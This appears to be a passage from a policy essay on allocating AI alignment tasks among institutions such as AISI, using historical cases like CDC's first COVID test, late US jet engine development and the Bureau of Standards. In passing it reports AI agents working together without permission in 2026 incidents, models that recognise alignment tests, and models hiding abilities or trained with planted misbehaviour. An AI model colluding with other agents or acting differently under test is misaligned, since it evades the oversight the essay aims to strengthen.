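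Changing the rule earlier would have helped, though perhaps less than those numbers suggest. Samples of the virus were scarce, and 173 of 226 developers who answered a later survey said they had trouble getting material for checking their tests. Looser rules also let some poor tests onto the market. But the HHS Office of Inspector General found that the government had no plan in case CDC's test failed.

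An FDA official who visited CDC concluded that the design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing had caused the problem, but CDC's own scientists later found two faults. In *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) traced the N1 problem to synthetic genetic material that had probably got in during quality checks, and the N3 problem to a design flaw that let two of its ingredients stick to each other and produce a signal. N3 gave false signals in up to 2% of water samples even with ingredients made by a commercial supplier, and in 97% with ingredients from CDC's first batch. The fault grew worse with age, and some of the kits they tested were 21 months old, so the rate in February 2020 may have been lower.

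CDC asked outside experts to comment on the design of a later test and tried it in three public health laboratories before finishing it. The same steps might have caught the N3 fault in the earlier test, but they wouldn't have provided a second test if that one still failed.

AISI's pause in its riskiest cyber evaluations after July 2026 raises the same problem. If a law had made AISI the only body allowed to run such tests, Britain would have had none during the pause. A government that gives one evaluator a monopoly should therefore choose a backup in advance, with its own tasks and security-cleared staff, and decide when to use it.

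### Why America was late to develop jet engines

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's forerunner, was the US government's main aviation research body. In 1916 it decided to leave engine research mostly to manufacturers, the armed services and the National Bureau of Standards. Alex Roland explains in an official history, put online by NASA (2024), that engines seemed a mature technology, while aerodynamics was new. The committee put most of its money into wind tunnels.

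In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the Bureau of Standards studied jet propulsion at the army's request. He calculated that at 250 miles per hour, the highest speed then expected, a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine for the same power. He also assumed that an aircraft turbine would be as heavy as the ones in blast furnaces, although engineers could already have made a much lighter one.

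The conclusion about fuel depended on speed. An engine pushes an aircraft forward by throwing air backwards, and any energy left in that moving air is wasted. If the aircraft flies at speed V and the exhaust leaves the engine at speed w, the share of the exhaust's added energy that does useful work is at most

2V / (V + w).

With an exhaust speed of 2,000 feet per second (about 1,360 miles per hour), this is 31% at 250 miles per hour and 54% at 500. By the late 1930s the fastest aircraft were approaching 500, but the committee's Langley laboratory didn't start to rework Buckingham's figures until January 1939.

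No institution had clear responsibility for checking sooner. The armed services asked the Bureau of Standards or the National Academy of Sciences about jets, but never the aeronautics committee. That committee's chairman, Joseph Ames, told budget officials in 1937 that it needed no more money for engine research. In June 1940, an Academy committee judged gas turbines too heavy for aircraft, ten months after a German jet had flown.

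General Hap Arnold, the head of the Army Air Corps, learned of German progress early in 1941 and asked for urgent action. The aeronautics committee set up a special group under William Durand, an 82-year-old engineer. Arnold kept makers of piston engines out of the group because he expected them to oppose anything radical. Within five months, the group had recommended development contracts for three turbine manufacturers, all of which had seats on it. The decision was quick, but excluding the piston-engine makers had given the turbine makers a say in their own contracts.

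Arnold also obtained the design of a British jet engine, promised to keep it secret and had General Electric copy it. Engineers at the Langley laboratory didn't know about this and spent two years developing a less promising system, in which a piston engine drove a fan. General Electric had two jet teams that didn't know about each other. Arnold had filled the gap, but hardly anyone knew, so engineers kept working on a problem that others had largely solved.

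Historians disagree about the main cause of the delay. Roland thinks the aeronautics committee did no better or worse than the other institutions responsible for engines, although it had often boasted that anticipating the needs of aviation was its job. James Hansen's history of Langley, also published by NASA (2023), gives more weight to ignorance and habit. In 1928 the laboratory's engine specialists dismissed a navy lieutenant's proposal for a turbine jet. Eastman Jacobs, who worked on aerodynamics, suggested some simple tests, but the head of the laboratory refused. *Missed opportunities* (1989), a master's thesis, attributes the delay to the committee's structure and its strategy of improving existing technology, and also examines Arnold's part in shutting the committee out.

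Clearly assigning responsibility might have been enough if Roland is right, but it would have achieved little if Hansen is right, because an owner devoted to piston engines would have given the same answer as before. Jacobs's small experiment would have been useful either way.

### One adviser for Frank Whittle

In 1929 Frank Whittle, a 22-year-old officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, realised that a gas turbine could drive an aircraft with its exhaust alone. He took the idea to the Air Ministry, which relied mainly on the advice of Alan Griffith, a scientist at its laboratory. Griffith had published a theory of turbine design in 1926 and wanted to use a turbine to drive a propeller. He found a mistake in Whittle's calculations and thought some of his assumptions were too optimistic. The ministry told Whittle that no available material could withstand the heat and stress.

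Whittle applied for a patent in January 1930 and let it lapse five years later, when the ministry wouldn't pay the £5 renewal fee. Two former RAF officers then helped find private investors, who backed a new company called Power Jets in 1936. It ran its first engine in April 1937. The ministry started contributing money in 1938 and became much more enthusiastic after a demonstration in 1939. Britain's first jet aircraft flew in May 1941.

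Some of Griffith's doubts were reasonable. The metals of 1929 were inadequate, and most modern jets use the kind of compressor Griffith preferred, which pushes air straight through the engine. But the government did very little with Griffith's own design until about 1936, so turning Whittle away left it with almost no work on aircraft turbines.

John Golley's biography, written with Whittle's help, describes how officials repeatedly obstructed him. The historians Andrew Nahum and Hermione Giffard think this account is too simple. The RAF was impressed enough to send Whittle to Cambridge University, as *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* in Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports. The RAF later let him work on the engine while he was still an officer. Giffard adds that histories centred on inventors neglect the large companies that turned early engines into reliable products.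 Nobody can now tell how much Griffith's attachment to a rival design affected the advice. The ministry could have avoided this question by asking a second specialist who had no design of their own.

Alignment has so few specialists that this is hard to arrange. If AISI and a large foundation both reject a theorist's proposal, the same expert may have reviewed it both times. Developers are unlikely to support the work instead if, as Irving argues, their safety teams pursue a narrow range of strategies. A funder could send a sample of rejected proposals to reviewers from another field, such as cryptography or economics. When a rejection depends on one doubtful assumption, the funder could also offer a few thousand pounds to test it.

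### A list of tasks and owners

A government can look for gaps by listing alignment tasks alongside the institutions that might do them. Each task should be specific enough for a research director to say whether anyone on the staff worked on it last year. For example, "interpretability" is too broad, but "check whether deception probes work on released models" is about right.

Whoever keeps the list should ask each institution separately how many people are working on a task, which models they can use, and when their money runs out. They should also ask who is doing the tasks that the institution has left alone. In 1935 the aeronautics committee might have answered that the Bureau of Standards was responsible for jet engines, and the Bureau might have answered that its main study of them was 12 years old.

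The list then names an owner and a backup for each task, and marks any task that lacks an owner, access or funding. If an institution has rejected an approach, the list should state the assumption behind the decision. Engineers who read "jets are uneconomic at 250 miles per hour" would have known to repeat the calculation once aircraft flew faster.

Counts of papers help to show where researchers' attention goes. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Few or none covered three subjects that they thought companies would continue to have little reason to study:

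- models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave
- the safety of several AI systems interacting
- systems designed from the start to be safe

The count is old and leaves out unpublished work. The forecast was also partly wrong, because Anthropic staff have since helped build dozens of models with planted misbehaviour.

A low count doesn't prove that a subject deserves more money, so a funder also needs expert opinion. In 2025 Joe O'Brien and colleagues published a survey of 53 specialists on how important each of 105 areas of AI reliability and security research was and how likely work on it was to succeed. Small differences in rank mean little with about half as many specialists as areas, but a subject that experts rate highly and few people study is a good candidate for the list. Estimates of how total spending divides between areas are less useful because they depend on guesses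 about what companies spend internally.

The table fills in the list for five tasks. The entries are judgements from public evidence, and the institutions' own answers might change them.

| Task | Owner | Backup | Available count | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations: test whether a model could help make a biological weapon | AISI | The American centre | AISI has over 100 technical staff for all its work | Access, since developers can refuse both |
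| Interpretability: check whether deception probes work on released models | AISI | A university group | 60.6% of recent papers in one survey used weak models | Access to the internals of closed models |
| Theory: establish when debate can be trusted | Resolution | University groups | The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications, in all fields | University funding for more than two years |
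| Neglected: study how large groups of agents behave | None | None | Few or no papers among the developers' 80 | An owner, and access to developers' records |
| Neglected: maintain a collection of models with known behaviour | None | None | Two teams made 56 and 720 models, each for one paper | An owner and permanent funding |

None of these counts measures exactly what a funder wants to know. AISI's staff figure, for instance, doesn't show how many people work on biology. Whoever keeps the list could get that number with one email. Collecting such numbers every year would be more useful than commissioning another general survey of the field.

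Large groups of agents are the more urgent of the two neglected subjects because agents worked together without permission in the incidents of summer 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, pays for research on how AI systems interact, but academics can't easily study the groups that developers run internally, whereas an embedded assessor could. METR would be a reasonable choice to lead this work if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to extend its access to records of these groups, and AISI could be the backup.

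A standards laboratory such as NPL could own the collection of models. AISI would have to help it choose them, because few metrologists know how a language model might hide an ability.

Some tasks that nobody does should be left undone, because alignment work could increase large-scale risks. Guest and colleagues describe four problems that could cause this and suggest ways to reduce each one. Before funding a neglected task, an official should therefore ask whether others have avoided it for a good reason. The institution with the most tasks on the list should not maintain it, because it would be judging its own performance. UK Research and Innovation would therefore be a better choice than AISI.

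### How the Bureau of Standards gave up weapons work

The right institution for a task can change. The National Bureau of Standards had developed weapons since the Second World War, including guided missiles and the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell near its target. In the 1952 fiscal year, during the Korean War, 80% of its budget came from the military. NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* reports that the Bureau almost lost its identity as the national measurement laboratory. The Bureau had plenty of money for other agencies' projects but too little for the work the law required of it.

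On 27 September 1953 the Bureau lost four divisions, which had between 1,600 and 2,000 staff and accounted for more than half of its $50 million annual budget. Physics Today's *NBS Loses Four Divisions* (1953) gave the budget figures and a total of about 1,600 staff. According to NIST's official history, almost 1,600 staff went to the army and more than 400 in Corona, California, went to the navy. A later article from the American Institute of Physics put the loss at about 40% of the Bureau's staff.

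A committee led by Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended the transfer. Schooley recounts that Sinclair Weeks, the commerce secretary, had asked for the review during the dispute over the battery additive AD-X2, hoping to make the Bureau's testing more businesslike. But the committee delivered its report on 15 October, after the divisions had left, and AIP notes that the government had announced its plan before then. So the published report didn't cause the transfer, though Kelly's group may have given the same advice privately beforehand.

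The committee found the Bureau's staff competent and their work essential, according to Physics Today's *The Kelly Committee Report*. It also advised the Bureau on the work that should remain there, calling for more measurement of physical constants and material properties and more improvement of standards and testing methods (Physics Today, *The Kelly Committee Reports*, 1953). Early in 1954 the Bureau appointed associate directors for physics, chemistry, testing and administration.

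The Bureau didn't immediately get more money for measurement when it gave up weapons work. Its own appropriation was falling sharply while it tried to rebuild its basic research, and rose only after the Soviet Union launched the first satellites in 1957. A minister who moves testing out of AISI to make room for research should put the research budget in writing first, or the Treasury may keep the savings.

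The move seems to have been fairly easy for the staff in Washington. Their laboratories were across the street from the rest of the Bureau. The army took over the laboratories and kept them running there, so the people who understood the fuzes stayed with the equipment and close to their former colleagues.

### When an alignment task should move

CDC's first COVID-19 test shows what can happen when work stays too long where it began. The laboratory that led the test was a research lab that normally had two or three scientists. On 15 January 2020, its head asked for about 20 more people with experience in manufacturing, quality control and regulation. About 13 came, some part-time, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). CDC sent the kits out before it had finished checking them. One scientist had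 to manage the project, take part in every stage and then find out why the kits had failed.

Designing a test was suitable work for a research laboratory, but making kits for more than 100 other laboratories was a manufacturing job. After the FDA allowed two contractors to make the test, they and CDC's other suppliers released over a million tests in the first week of March and over ten million in the third week. CDC could have brought in manufacturers in January, when its lead scientist said the laboratory didn't have the right staff.

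An alignment task can outgrow its owner in similar ways. Several signs are visible early enough to act on.

- **Other people can do it from written instructions.** If two testing firms get the same result as AISI without calling its staff for help, AISI no longer has to run the test itself.
- **The next step needs something the owner can't get.** A university group whose probe works on every open model it has tried should pass it to a developer or an embedded assessor, who can try it on a closed one.
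- **The number of users has grown sharply.** A researcher can maintain software for three colleagues, but 20 institutes need a permanent team that answers questions and fixes faults.
- **Outside orders are crowding out the owner's main job.** The Bureau of Standards had clearly passed this point by the time the military supplied 80% of its budget. An evaluator could review its commitments whenever work for others takes up half of its staff's time.
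- **A settled method has stopped working.** Once models regularly recognise an alignment test, running it more often is a waste of money. The task should go back to researchers who can design a different one.

The last sign means work can move in both directions. If AISI had given its cyber evaluations to a private firm before the July 2026 incident, it would have needed the right to take them back at once and the staff to run them. A contract for routine testing should include that right, and AISI should keep a few people who still practise the method.

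When a task moves, the new owner makes beginners' mistakes, and experienced staff may leave instead of moving with it. AISI has already lost much of its alignment team to Resolution, so it has few experienced people to spare for training others. To limit these problems, the old and new owners could both run the test on the next two major models and compare their results before the old owner stops. This would cost more for several months, but it would show whether the new team had missed anything, and the old team would still be there to explain it.
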